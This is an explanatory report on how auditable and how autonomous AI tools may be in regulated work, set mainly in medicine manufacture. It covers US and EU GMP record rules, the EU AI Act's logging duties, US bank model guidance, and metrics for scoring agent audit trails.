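# Auditability and autonomy in AI systems used in high-stakes regulated work

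## What auditability and autonomy mean in regulated work

A system is auditable if an authorised person can reconstruct what it did, check it against the rules and find who was responsible. It is autonomous to the extent that it decides and acts without a person approving each step. Both properties matter most in industries where a mistake can injure or ruin people and the law therefore requires records, such as medicine manufacture, medical devices and banking. Firms in these industries must be able to show, sometimes years later, who made a decision and why. They are now bringing in AI systems that draft, classify and check, and in some cases act. There is open disagreement about how much such a system may do without approval and what record it must leave.

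Medicine manufacturing shows the problem clearly because its rules, called good manufacturing practice (GMP), tie almost every decision to a document and a signature. The rules are meant to ensure that each batch meets the required quality.

### One batch, from recipe to release

The example here is a fictional batch of an injectable medicine at a plant that sells in both the United States and the EU, under rules that are in force.

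Drug manufacturing starts from a master record, which is the approved recipe. *§ 211.186 Master production and control records*, in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), requires one person to prepare and sign this record and a second person to check and sign it independently. The record lists every ingredient by weight, the full manufacturing instructions, and the highest and lowest yields the firm will accept without an investigation. The quality unit must also approve procedures and specifications that affect the drug's strength or purity. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives this department authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished products.

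For each production run, the plant fills in an exact copy of the master record, called the batch record. Each run needs its own lot number, which ties the batch record to the master record and lets the firm trace and recall what it made, as the trade magazine PharmTech explains. Operators enter dates, equipment, actual weights, laboratory results and yield. The eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978) also requires the identity of whoever performed each significant step and whoever supervised or checked it. If automated equipment performs the step, the record identifies the person who checked the machine's work. GMP therefore allowed machines to work without step-by-step approval well before generative AI, provided that a named person checked their work.

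Now suppose that during filling the air pressure that keeps contamination out of a clean room drifts outside its limits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) obliges staff to document production work as they do it, and to record and justify any deviation, meaning any departure from an approved procedure. Somebody then has to decide how serious the deviation is. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets out one way of doing so in a non-binding guide for vaccine makers, *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013). Staff ask whether the event could affect the product or its process, and whether it breaks a written procedure. If the answer to both is no, it is an incident, and a log entry is enough. Otherwise, or if there is doubt, it is a deviation of one of three classes:

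- minor, if it touches no quality attribute, critical process parameter or critical piece of equipment;
- major, if it does touch one of these but harm to patients is unlikely;
- critical, if harm to patients is highly probable.

In WHO's examples, a pressure reading outside its limits is minor in a washing area and major where staff fill sterile containers. WHO adds that a firm could class the examples differently with proper justification, and warns of the "natural bias from different people or groups".

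A deviation's class determines how much work follows. A minor deviation needs a description, a correction, a short conclusion and a database entry. For a major or critical one, the firm must also decide what happens to the batch, look for the root cause, take corrective action and verify that the action worked. If a serious deviation is wrongly classed as minor, the error can go unnoticed because the investigation that would have exposed it may never start. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* that the person who investigates a deviation cannot also approve the resulting corrective action.

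After production, the quality unit reviews all the records. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires this review before a batch can be released. It also requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy, with a written record, and the investigation must extend to other batches that the same fault may have affected.

For the EU market one more signature is necessary. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a Qualified Person, a named individual with legal duties, must certify each batch before anyone may sell it. Until then the batch stays at the plant or travels only under quarantine. The Qualified Person must personally ensure three things: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the firm has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into a register, which the firm keeps for at least five years. Another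 21 points, among them that all records are complete and that investigations have gone far enough, are the Qualified Person's responsibility too, but trained staff or third parties may do the work. A batch with an unexpected deviation can still pass if it meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds the effect negligible. (The EU has a new pharmaceutical framework on the way, but according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), most of it applies only 24 months after entry into force, and the existing directive governs until then.)

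The Qualified Person signs without watching the filling line or reading every page, relying on other people's checks and on a quality system he or she has reason to trust. Human control in this industry already works largely through records, which is why a tool that writes or reads those records matters so much.

### Where two AI tools would sit

Sorting deviations and releasing batches are two of the slowest steps on this path. *Accelerating Decision Velocity* (Langer and Vuolo, 2026) attributes the delay to the effort of gathering evidence about batch history, equipment state, operator actions and materials from systems that do not connect. The paper is a practitioners' argument for a particular way of organising factories, not a measurement, but its diagnosis is consistent with the paperwork described above.

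Classifying deviations is one task that could be automated. In the design that Rombach and colleagues propose, workflow software determines when a classification is due. It then gives a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, the description of the deviation, the relevant passages of the firm's procedures, and figures on how severe earlier cases were. The model must return minor, major or critical. The software checks that the answer is one of those three and that "critical" triggers the mandatory notice to the regulator. If either check fails, the software prompts the model again and states the fault. The model cannot skip a step or choose the next one. Rombach and colleagues stress that it can still be wrong. If it classifies a dangerous deviation as "minor", the answer passes both checks.

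The other candidate is a tool that checks batch documents. It compares the completed batch record with the master record and flags blanks, missing signatures and values outside their limits. The reviewer can then concentrate on the flagged entries, a practice known as review by exception. Langer and Vuolo call this practice a coveted target that plants find hard to reach because their information is inconsistent. The tool would run just before the quality unit's review. Its dangerous error is missing a discrepancy, because nobody will see it if the reviewer reads only the flagged entries.

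### Auditability and its neighbours

Accountability is the duty of a person or firm to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. Software has no such duty. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that a manufacturer had used AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal) to create specifications and production records without adequate review. Drapeau (2026) notes in *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* that the warning letter went to the manufacturer.

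*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "accountability" more narrowly, to mean an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. In that sense, the paper's main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is close to true by definition. In the legal sense, accountability depends less on auditability. A firm can have to answer for a bad batch even if it has lost the records, but it cannot show which decision went wrong or clear the people who did their jobs. The paper sets five conditions for auditability, ranging from recoverable actions to evidence that nobody can alter without being detected.

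Three other properties are easy to confuse with it.

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are right. A classifier might agree with a panel of experts in 98 cases out of 100 but store only its final labels. It would be accurate, but an investigator couldn't use its records to find out why it disagreed with the panel in the other two cases. A crude set of rules that misjudges many deviations is inaccurate, but it is fully auditable if it logs every input and every rule it applied.

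Transparency is openness about how a system works in general. Even if a vendor publishes its code and test results, a plant using the system may be unable to tell which version of the model classified last Tuesday's deviation.

Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for an output that a person can follow. Its border with auditability is less clear. A plant can store the input, model version, output and approver's name for every case even though nobody can say why the model's parameters produced the output "minor". An LLM will also give a fluent reason on request, but its fluency doesn't show that the reason played any part in the output. Nian and colleagues treat interpretability largely as a question of whether the record keeps enough detail. By contrast, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of AI safety research priorities,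 lists auditability, legibility (a close relative of explainability) and human oversight as separate principles among ten for managing AI agents. Keeping them separate is safer, because a firm can buy a system with one of these properties and believe that it also has another.

### Who acts, and when a person comes in

Autonomy is a matter of degree, with three main levels. The system *advises* if a person makes the decision and carries it out. For example, the classifier shows "major" on a screen, and a quality officer decides for herself and fills in the form. The system *acts after approval* if it prepares the entry and the entry takes effect when she approves it. It *acts alone* if it writes the class into the record and sends the case onward without anyone's approval. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reserves "full autonomy" for this last level, in which the AI both makes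 decisions and carries them out. Even then, a person has usually set the goal, and the agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose how to reach it.

The label "human in the loop" covers too many of these cases to be informative. Drapeau compares a workflow in which a human decides and AI executes with one in which AI interprets, decides and executes before a human approves. Both include a human, but in the second, the approval is a check on something the AI has already done.

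*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates autonomy, or how much a system acts without human involvement, from agency, or what it can do at all, and gives each five levels. Agency ranges from reasoning over material that someone supplies to writing in authoritative records. A document checker that runs unattended every night has high autonomy, but if it can only append comments, its agency is modest and its mistakes are easy to undo. Drapeau makes finer distinctions, with six kinds of decision right that range from observing to approving.

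### Four combinations

Making an AI system more autonomous does not necessarily make it less auditable. Systems exist with all four combinations: high in both, low in both, autonomous but hard to audit, and auditable but with little autonomy.

A rule-based temperature controller is both highly autonomous and highly auditable. It opens and closes a valve all day without human approval, and it logs every reading, setting and valve movement. Because its rules are fixed, an engineer can run last month's readings through it again and get the same actions.

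A batch-document checker that only advises, and that stores every flag beside the reviewer's signed response, has low autonomy and high auditability.

An agent has high autonomy and low auditability if it searches old deviations, picks the relevant ones, classifies the new case and routes it, while the log keeps only the final entry. Drapeau describes a failure of this kind, in which the agent returns five related events, a competent reviewer assesses all five, and nobody learns that the search had excluded a sixth event more consequential than the other five.

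An expert's unaided visual judgement is low in both auditability and system autonomy. When an inspector holds a vial to the light and passes it, no system has decided anything. The record shows a name, a time and the word "pass", but not what she saw. She is still accountable, and an investigator can question her later but cannot reproduce her observation. This case weakens the assumption that a decision can be reconstructed simply because a person made it, yet comparisons of AI with human work often leave it out.

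The two properties may still conflict in practice. The controller is easy to audit because it has few rules and always gives the same output for the same input. An LLM agent is useful for tasks for which nobody can write such rules, and each choice it makes is one more thing to record. Safin and Balta want designers to address auditability and reversibility at the outset rather than retrofit them after deployment. Langer and Vuolo are more optimistic. They expect a well-designed digital workflow to produce its evidence trail as a by-product, so that speed and audit readiness improve together.

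### The dispute

One camp puts reconstruction and human control first. Nian and colleagues argue that safety training and runtime defences make harmful actions less likely, but don't establish what happened once an agent has acted. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives a reason not to treat an agent like another employee. An agent can mistake correlation for cause, and if an outside firm built it, its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect or correct. In its letter, the FDA also calls for human control, requiring an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear what AI agents produce for GMP work. Reconstruction and human control are separate demands, however, because reconstructing what happened requires a trustworthy record but does not by itself require a person to approve each action.

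A rival view is that measured performance should decide whether an AI tool needs human approval for each case. A signature on the release form does not help a patient who receives a contaminated injection. People classify the same deviation differently, as WHO concedes in its warning about bias, and some of their judgements leave no record. If a tool makes fewer serious errors than staff on the same cases, letting staff overrule it may cause avoidable deaths. But performance is hard to measure. Critical deviations should be rare in a well-run plant, so a test set contains few of them, and its "right" answers are usually earlier human classifications. Measuring performance also requires records, so even on this view the tool must be auditable.

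Others want autonomy to grow with evidence and shrink with the severity of possible harm. Drapeau would widen an agent's permissions only as the evidence for doing so grows. Rombach and colleagues would fully automate the first summary of a deviation, but keep human approval for any severity classification that triggers a report to the authorities. Between those extremes, the novelty of the case, the quality of the evidence and the model's uncertainty would determine whether a person steps in. This compromise is appealing, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The deviation classifier also assigns the severity that determines how much review a case gets, so a critical deviation misclassified as minor would get the lightest review. Rombach and colleagues suggest escalating any case where the model's uncertainty is high, whatever the case's default risk tier. This works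 only to the extent that the model's uncertainty is high when its classification is wrong.

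## Record-keeping rules in medicine manufacture, EU law and banking

Both sides of this dispute need records. In regulated work, the law determines much of what a firm must keep, and the requirements vary considerably by industry. A medicine maker must be able to trace changes to individual entries in a batch record. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs from AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, though most AI in a medicine plant falls outside that class. US bank supervisors recommend that banks test and document their models, but their guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

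### Electronic records in US medicine plants

The main US text on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA issued in 1997 and is still in force. Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), sets the conditions under which the FDA treats electronic records as equal to paper ones and electronic signatures as equal to handwritten ones. Other FDA rules, such as those on batch records, determine which records a plant must keep, and Part 11 applies once the plant keeps those records on a computer.

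Its core requirements concern closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records also control who has access. The firm must:

- validate the system, which includes showing that it works reliably and that altered or invalid records can be detected;
- restrict access to authorised people, and check each user's authority to sign, to alter a record or to perform the operation at hand;
- keep a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete records;
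- enforce the permitted order of steps, where that is appropriate;
- be able to produce complete copies for FDA inspectors.

A change to a record must not hide the earlier value, and the firm must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself. For batch records, § 211.180 of the manufacturing rules normally sets the minimum at one year after the batch expires.

In an open system, where someone other than the firm controls access, the firm needs additional measures such as encryption. This could matter for an AI tool that runs on a vendor's servers, because the firm has to establish who controls access there.

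A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each electronic signature belongs to one individual, and the firm may never reassign it. A signature that doesn't rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. Firms must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions they initiate under their signatures.

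According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing certain Part 11 provisions on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. This discretion does not extend to the underlying manufacturing rules. A plant that switched off its audit trail might avoid a citation under Part 11 but still receive one under the manufacturing rules if it could no longer show that its batch records were complete.

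### One changed field

Suppose an operator is weighing an ingredient for the injectable batch. At 14:05 she types 12.60 kg, although the balance shows 12.06 kg. She notices the error at 14:20 and corrects it. The system checks that her account may change this field, keeps the old value readable, and records her identity and the time of the change. EU guidance also requires a reason for the change. Part 11 does not expressly require one, but a plant that sells in both the US and the EU will make her enter it.

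A common way to judge such an entry is by nine data-integrity principles known as ALCOA+. The acronym covers the first five, which the FDA also used in its 2018 guidance on data integrity, and the plus sign stands for another four. ALCOA+ has no legal force of its own. It is shorthand for duties that are scattered across the rules. Applied to the corrected weight, the principles mean the following:

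- **Attributable:** the record shows that this operator changed the value.
- **Legible:** a reviewer can read and understand both values years later.
- **Contemporaneous:** she made the correction when she found the error, and the system stamped it at 14:20. She did not reconstruct it at the end of her shift.
- **Original:** the first capture of the weight, here the balance's own printout or data file, survives, or a verified true copy does.
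- **Accurate:** 12.06 kg is what the balance measured.
- **Complete:** nothing is missing, including the wrong first entry.
- **Consistent:** the time stamps run in the right order and the weight agrees with related records, such as the stock ledger.
- **Enduring:** the record is on a medium that will last for the whole retention period.
- **Available:** an inspector can obtain it at any point in that period.

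The document checker could instead make the correction itself, by comparing the typed weight with the balance file, finding the mismatch and overwriting the entry. Most of the nine principles are easy to apply to software, which may well be better than people at recording things on time. Attribution is harder, because if the tool works through the operator's account, the audit trail will show her as the author of a change she didn't make. If the tool also signs in her name, it violates Part 11, which allows only the genuine owner of a signature to use it.

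Giving the tool its own account solves the attribution problem, but that account cannot sign anything, because Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the equivalent of an individual's handwritten signature. Part 11's phrase "operator entries and actions" also may not cover changes that software makes unprompted. A careful firm would log them anyway, since it has to be able to detect altered records regardless of who or what altered them.

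### How much checking a computer needs

A second US rule, § 211.68 in the eCFR (*Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*), covers computers. It dates from 1978 and was last amended in 2008. It lets a plant use computers for any function they perform satisfactorily, as long as staff check them routinely under a written programme and keep records of the checks.

Only authorised personnel may institute changes to master records or other records, so a document checker that overwrites a recorded weight may break this rule. The firm could argue that the people who configured and approved the tool instituted the change, but its position would be safer if the tool proposed the correction and the operator accepted it.

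The plant must also check the computer's inputs and outputs for accuracy. How thoroughly and how often it checks depends on "the complexity and reliability of the computer or related system". This matters for the dispute over autonomy because a firm can check less as evidence of reliability accumulates. The wording suggests that a firm could check only a sample of outputs if its tool were simple and had a good record. An LLM is among the most complex kinds of software, so a firm would need strong evidence of its reliability to do the same.

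The rule works best for outputs that have a correct value. Staff can check a calculated yield by hand, but they can check the class "minor" only against another person's judgement. To catch discrepancies the document checker missed, someone would have to reread a sample of the unflagged entries in full, which would use up some of the time that review by exception was meant to save.

For certain operations, including weighing ingredients and calculating yields, the manufacturing rules require one person to do the work and another to check it. § 211.68 also allows automated equipment to do the work, but a person must still check that the equipment did it properly.

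The backup provision is less well suited to generative AI. A plant must back up the data entered into its computers, except data that computerisation eliminates, such as laboratory calculations. For those, it must keep a written record of the program and the validation data. This suits software like the temperature controller, which an investigator can run again. An LLM may answer differently the second time, so keeping the program would not be enough to recover the first answer.

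### The EU's manufacturing guide and its revision

The EU's counterparts are Chapter 4 (documentation) and Annex 11 (computerised systems) of its GMP guide. The current versions date from 2011. Both are guidance, but EU legislation obliges makers of human medicines to follow the principles of GMP, and inspectors use the guide to interpret those principles. A firm that departs from the guide should therefore expect to justify its alternative.

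The rules for veterinary medicines changed on 16 July 2026. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that a new regulation made the guide's requirements directly applicable law, replacing "should" with "shall". One of the regulation's annexes covers computerised systems and data integrity. A plant that makes both human and veterinary medicines may now be legally bound on its veterinary line by requirements that are only guidance on its human line.

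Part 11 requires an audit trail, whereas under Annex 11 firms should only consider, based on a risk assessment, building one into the system to record GMP-relevant changes and deletions. Annex 11 goes further than Part 11 on other points, since it says staff should document the reason for each such change or deletion and review the audit trail regularly. Regular review matters because an unread audit trail can help an investigator afterwards but can't stop a bad batch from leaving the plant. Under Chapter 4, anyone who alters an entry should also sign and date the change and leave the original readable. Firms must keep batch documents until one year after the batch expires or five years after the Qualified Person certifies it, whichever is later.

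Annex 11 also addresses how much software may do on its own. When someone enters critical data by hand, either another operator or validated software may perform the second check that should follow. But if a plant records batch certification in a computer system, the system should allow only Qualified Persons to certify, using an electronic signature. More generally, when a computer replaces a manual operation, product quality must not fall and the overall risk of the process must not rise. Advocates of measured performance want this kind of comparison between a computer and the people it replaces, but it is difficult to make if the plant never measured how often those people were wrong.

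Annex 11 and Chapter 4 are both under revision. The drafts came out on 7 July 2025, alongside a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, and were open for comment until 7 October 2025 (*Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4*). GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* reports that draft Chapter 4 makes risk-based data governance a core element for paper, digital and hybrid documents, and that draft Annex 11 tightens the requirements on suppliers, audit trails, electronic signatures and security.

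Sabine Paris's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reported from an industry conference in April 2026 that the drafters of the revision had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22. They had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but still had to review them in detail. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending all three final texts to the European Commission. In mid-November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called Annex 22 a draft. The 2011 texts apply until the Commission publishes final versions.

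### The AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI across all industries. It divides its heaviest duties, which apply to high-risk systems, between the provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Four articles deal with records and human control.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Providers of other high-risk systems therefore have to work out what to log, whereas a medicine maker already knows that it must record each change.

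Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law provides differently. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion that one should reject. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

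These rules do not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 14, other high-risk systems may act alone if the oversight is proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were running late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health digest* (2026) notes. There are now two dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out:

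- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and access to essential services. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the product-safety laws in Section A of Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

### Whether AI in medicine manufacture is high-risk

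Normally it is not. A system can become high-risk in two ways, and neither fits a deviation classifier or a batch-document checker.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is by having a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, but not medicine manufacture.

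The other way is for the AI to be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and for that product to require assessment by an outside body. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment, but not the law on medicines, which are authorised through a separate system.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that a firm uses solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A safety component must still belong to a product that Annex I covers, and Annex I does not cover medicines. A classifier that assesses deviations in a medicine plant therefore does not meet that requirement, even though it could endanger patients if it labels a dangerous deviation "minor".

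There are some exceptions. AI that keeps the pressure in a steriliser within safe limits could be a safety component of pressure equipment. An AI tool that used a plant's deviation data to score individual operators could fall under the employment heading of Annex III. For AI in machinery, such as a robot on a packaging line, the Omnibus moved most of the requirements from the AI Act to the machinery regulation. The Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028.

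Official guidance on classification is still unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on guidelines in September 2026, and that the industry association MedTech Europe saw legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI.

AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment is generally high-risk, so the device's maker will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. To reduce duplication, the European Union instructed the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already gives equivalent protection. Medicine plants don't have this overlap, and the Act imposes no AI-specific logging duty on them. Their duties come from the older GMP texts, at least until Annex 22 is final.

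### Bank models and independent challenge

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. From 2011, the central US guidance on the risks of using such models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in parallel. The guidance's best-known idea was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with no stake in a model should criticise it and be able to get it changed.

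On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change to national banks. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

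The new text still includes effective challenge. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Suppose a bank builds a model of loan defaults using data from five good years. A challenger tests it on loans from a later, worse year, finds that it predicts too few defaults, and has it recalibrated before the bank relies on it.

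According to the Federal Reserve, validating a model means checking whether its design and assumptions are sound, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. Banks are better placed than medicine plants to compare outputs with outcomes, because a borrower eventually repays or defaults.

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends more rigour for models with greater materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it pays closer attention to the model's limits and applies suitable controls. Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This gives small teams more flexibility, but it also makes it easier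 for a bank to place reviewers close to the people they are supposed to challenge.

Non-compliance with the guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which it does not count as a model. In a footnote, it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although a bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for them. A bank using an LLM agent to sort fraud alerts would therefore have no specific guidance from this text on who should challenge the agent or how. KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies intend to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

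Other rules govern records of individual loan decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, lenders must generally keep consumer applications for 25 months and must be able to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In the EU, Annex III of the AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to the National Law Review, so European lenders using such AI will have to keep the logs the Act requires from December 2027.

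### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the firm records | For how long | Who checks | What autonomy it permits | Legal status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicine manufacture: Part 11 and § 211.68 | Operator entries, changes and deletions in required electronic records; signatures; checks on equipment | Audit trail as long as its record; batch records normally until one year after expiry | A person who checks the equipment's work; the quality unit; FDA inspectors | For some steps a machine can replace one of two people; it cannot sign | Binding regulations; FDA uses discretion on parts of Part 11 |
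| EU medicine manufacture: Chapter 4 and Annex 11 | GMP-relevant changes and deletions, with reasons; audit trail according to risk | Batch documents until one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is later | A second operator or validated software; the Qualified Person; national inspectors | Software can perform the second check on typed data; only a Qualified Person can certify | 2011 guidance for human medicines, with revisions in draft; separate binding rules for veterinary medicines |
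| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Trained overseers at the deployer; the provider; public authorities; outside assessors for some products | Action without case-by-case approval, if people can oversee, override and stop the system; stricter for remote biometric identification | In force, but these duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
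| US bank models: SR 26-2 | Inventory of models; design, tests, limits and performance | No fixed period | Objective experts with standing to force changes; internal audit; supervisors | No fixed limit; more oversight for more material models | Non-enforceable guidance; excludes generative and agentic AI |

A medicine plant should not apply the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs to its own AI tools, because it must keep batch records much longer. For a batch with a two-year shelf life, US rules require the plant to keep records for about three years after manufacture, and the EU guide requires at least five years after certification. If the plant deleted its classifier's logs after six months and a patient complained in the second year, an investigator would find the deviation and its class in the batch file but no record of how the classifier chose that class.

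The regimes also differ in what a record describes. A GMP record covers a single batch and any changes to the record's entries, while the documentation in bank guidance covers the whole model, including its assumptions, tests and known weaknesses. An investigator looking into a misclassified deviation would need both to see what happened in that case and whether the model was prone to that mistake. For an AI agent, even both might not be enough, because none of the four regimes in the table expressly requires a firm to keep the agent's prompt or the documents it retrieved.

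## Recording what an AI system did and why

These regimes require audit trails that record changes to data. When an AI agent reclassifies a deviation from minor to major, most of the steps leading to that change are searches and reads. These steps alter no field, so the audit trail doesn't record them, and there is nobody to ask about them.

Drapeau lists what an investigator would want to know about such a case: the objective the agent received, the information it retrieved and excluded, the tools it called, the intermediate conclusions that shaped later steps, the model and configuration in use, and where a person stepped in. In the filling-room pressure deviation, for example, the agent might search old cases for "pressure excursion" and miss one that an earlier team filed as "differential alarm". It might also open a superseded revision of the procedure. Either mistake could change the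 deviation's classification, and neither would show up in a record of changed fields.

### Decision provenance

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) calls the broader record "decision provenance", a term adapted from data management. In that field, the provenance of a piece of data is where it came from, where it went and what happened to it on the way. Decision provenance covers the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and the effects that followed from it.

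In the filling-room case, the chain might start with a badly calibrated pressure sensor. Its reading enters the monitoring system, which raises a deviation. The agent classifies the deviation, and the class determines how closely anyone examines the batch. If four firms supply the four systems, each may hold a log of its own part, and no single log connects the sensor to the batch. Singh and colleagues developed the concept mainly for arrangements like this, where no organisation can see the data beyond its own boundary. An investigator can use it to identify which component, and which firm, to examine more closely, though Singh and colleagues don't claim that it explains what happens inside a model.

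They distinguish two ways of capturing the record. With *disclosed* provenance, developers write the logging into the application, so it captures only what they thought to include. With *observed* provenance, the underlying platform captures whatever passes through it, which makes gaps less likely but produces a much larger and less selective record. A plant could combine the two by having the agent's software log its intermediate conclusions while a gateway between the agent and the quality database logs every query.

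Excluded information is the hardest part to record, because leaving a document out does not create a log entry. An investigator looking for the missing sixth event in Drapeau's example would have to repeat the search with the exact search terms and filters, the same version of the index, and the same cut-off below which the software dropped results. If the plant has since re-indexed its archive and kept no copy of the old index, the investigator may be unable to identify what was left out, even with a complete log.

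Some designers want the log to include reasons as well. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a reusable software component called an action audit trail, which should link each action to the request that triggered it and preserve the chain of reasoning. The paper's sample code fills in the time, session, function name, phase and any error details, but no reason. That is understandable, because software can read the time and function name directly, whereas a reason is more text that the model has generated.

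A record of one run also leaves out how the system came to be in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail that links technical events, such as a new model version or an edited prompt template, to the approvals and waivers that allowed them. In one fictional scenario, an assistant drafts notes for doctors. Months after its introduction, a safety office finds a cluster of patients who received late follow-up after abnormal test results. To establish whether the assistant contributed, the office needs to know which version and prompt template were active at each visit, who approved the wider rollout, and how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged. In many organisations this information is spread over vendor documents, configuration files and emails. A plant investigating a series of misclassified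 deviations would be in the same position.

### Five conditions and how to score them

Nian and colleagues give firms a way to measure whether a record is sufficient. They start with the finding an auditor wants to reach, which has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part corresponds to one condition, which has two metrics.

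Suppose the agent took ten relevant actions on the pressure deviation. It opened the deviation report, fetched the pressure readings, opened the procedure, searched the archive and read two old cases. It then returned "critical" but failed to trigger the mandatory notice to the regulator, so a software check rejected the answer. On its second attempt, it returned "major". It then obtained approval through the workflow software and filed the class.

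The plant requires five fields in every log entry: time, tool, input, output and the person responsible. The log includes the first four but not the person, because the agent works through a shared account. It also omits the rejected answer. The entries are stored in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit.

| Condition | What the auditor must establish | Metrics | Score in the example |
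|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Coverage: share of relevant actions in the log. Fidelity: average share of necessary fields kept for each logged action | 9/10 = 0.9; 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Phase coverage: share of phases visible in the log. Gap burden: steps or time in the missing phases | 4/5 = 0.8; 1 step |
| Policy checkability | Whether the run followed the rules | Decidability: share of rules that the log can settle. Detection latency: time from a violation until the log can reveal it | 2/4 = 0.5; no violation found |
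| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility. Depth: average number of links recovered | 0/10 = 0; 1.8 links |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the log is trustworthy | Strength: level 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to check the log | Level 0; nothing to verify |

The phases here are retrieval, first answer, retry, approval and filing, and the log does not show the first answer. Responsibility for each action is traced through three links: the tool that executed it, the agent that called the tool, and the person who started the agent. The log records two of these links for nine of the ten actions and none for the tenth, an average of 1.8 links per action.

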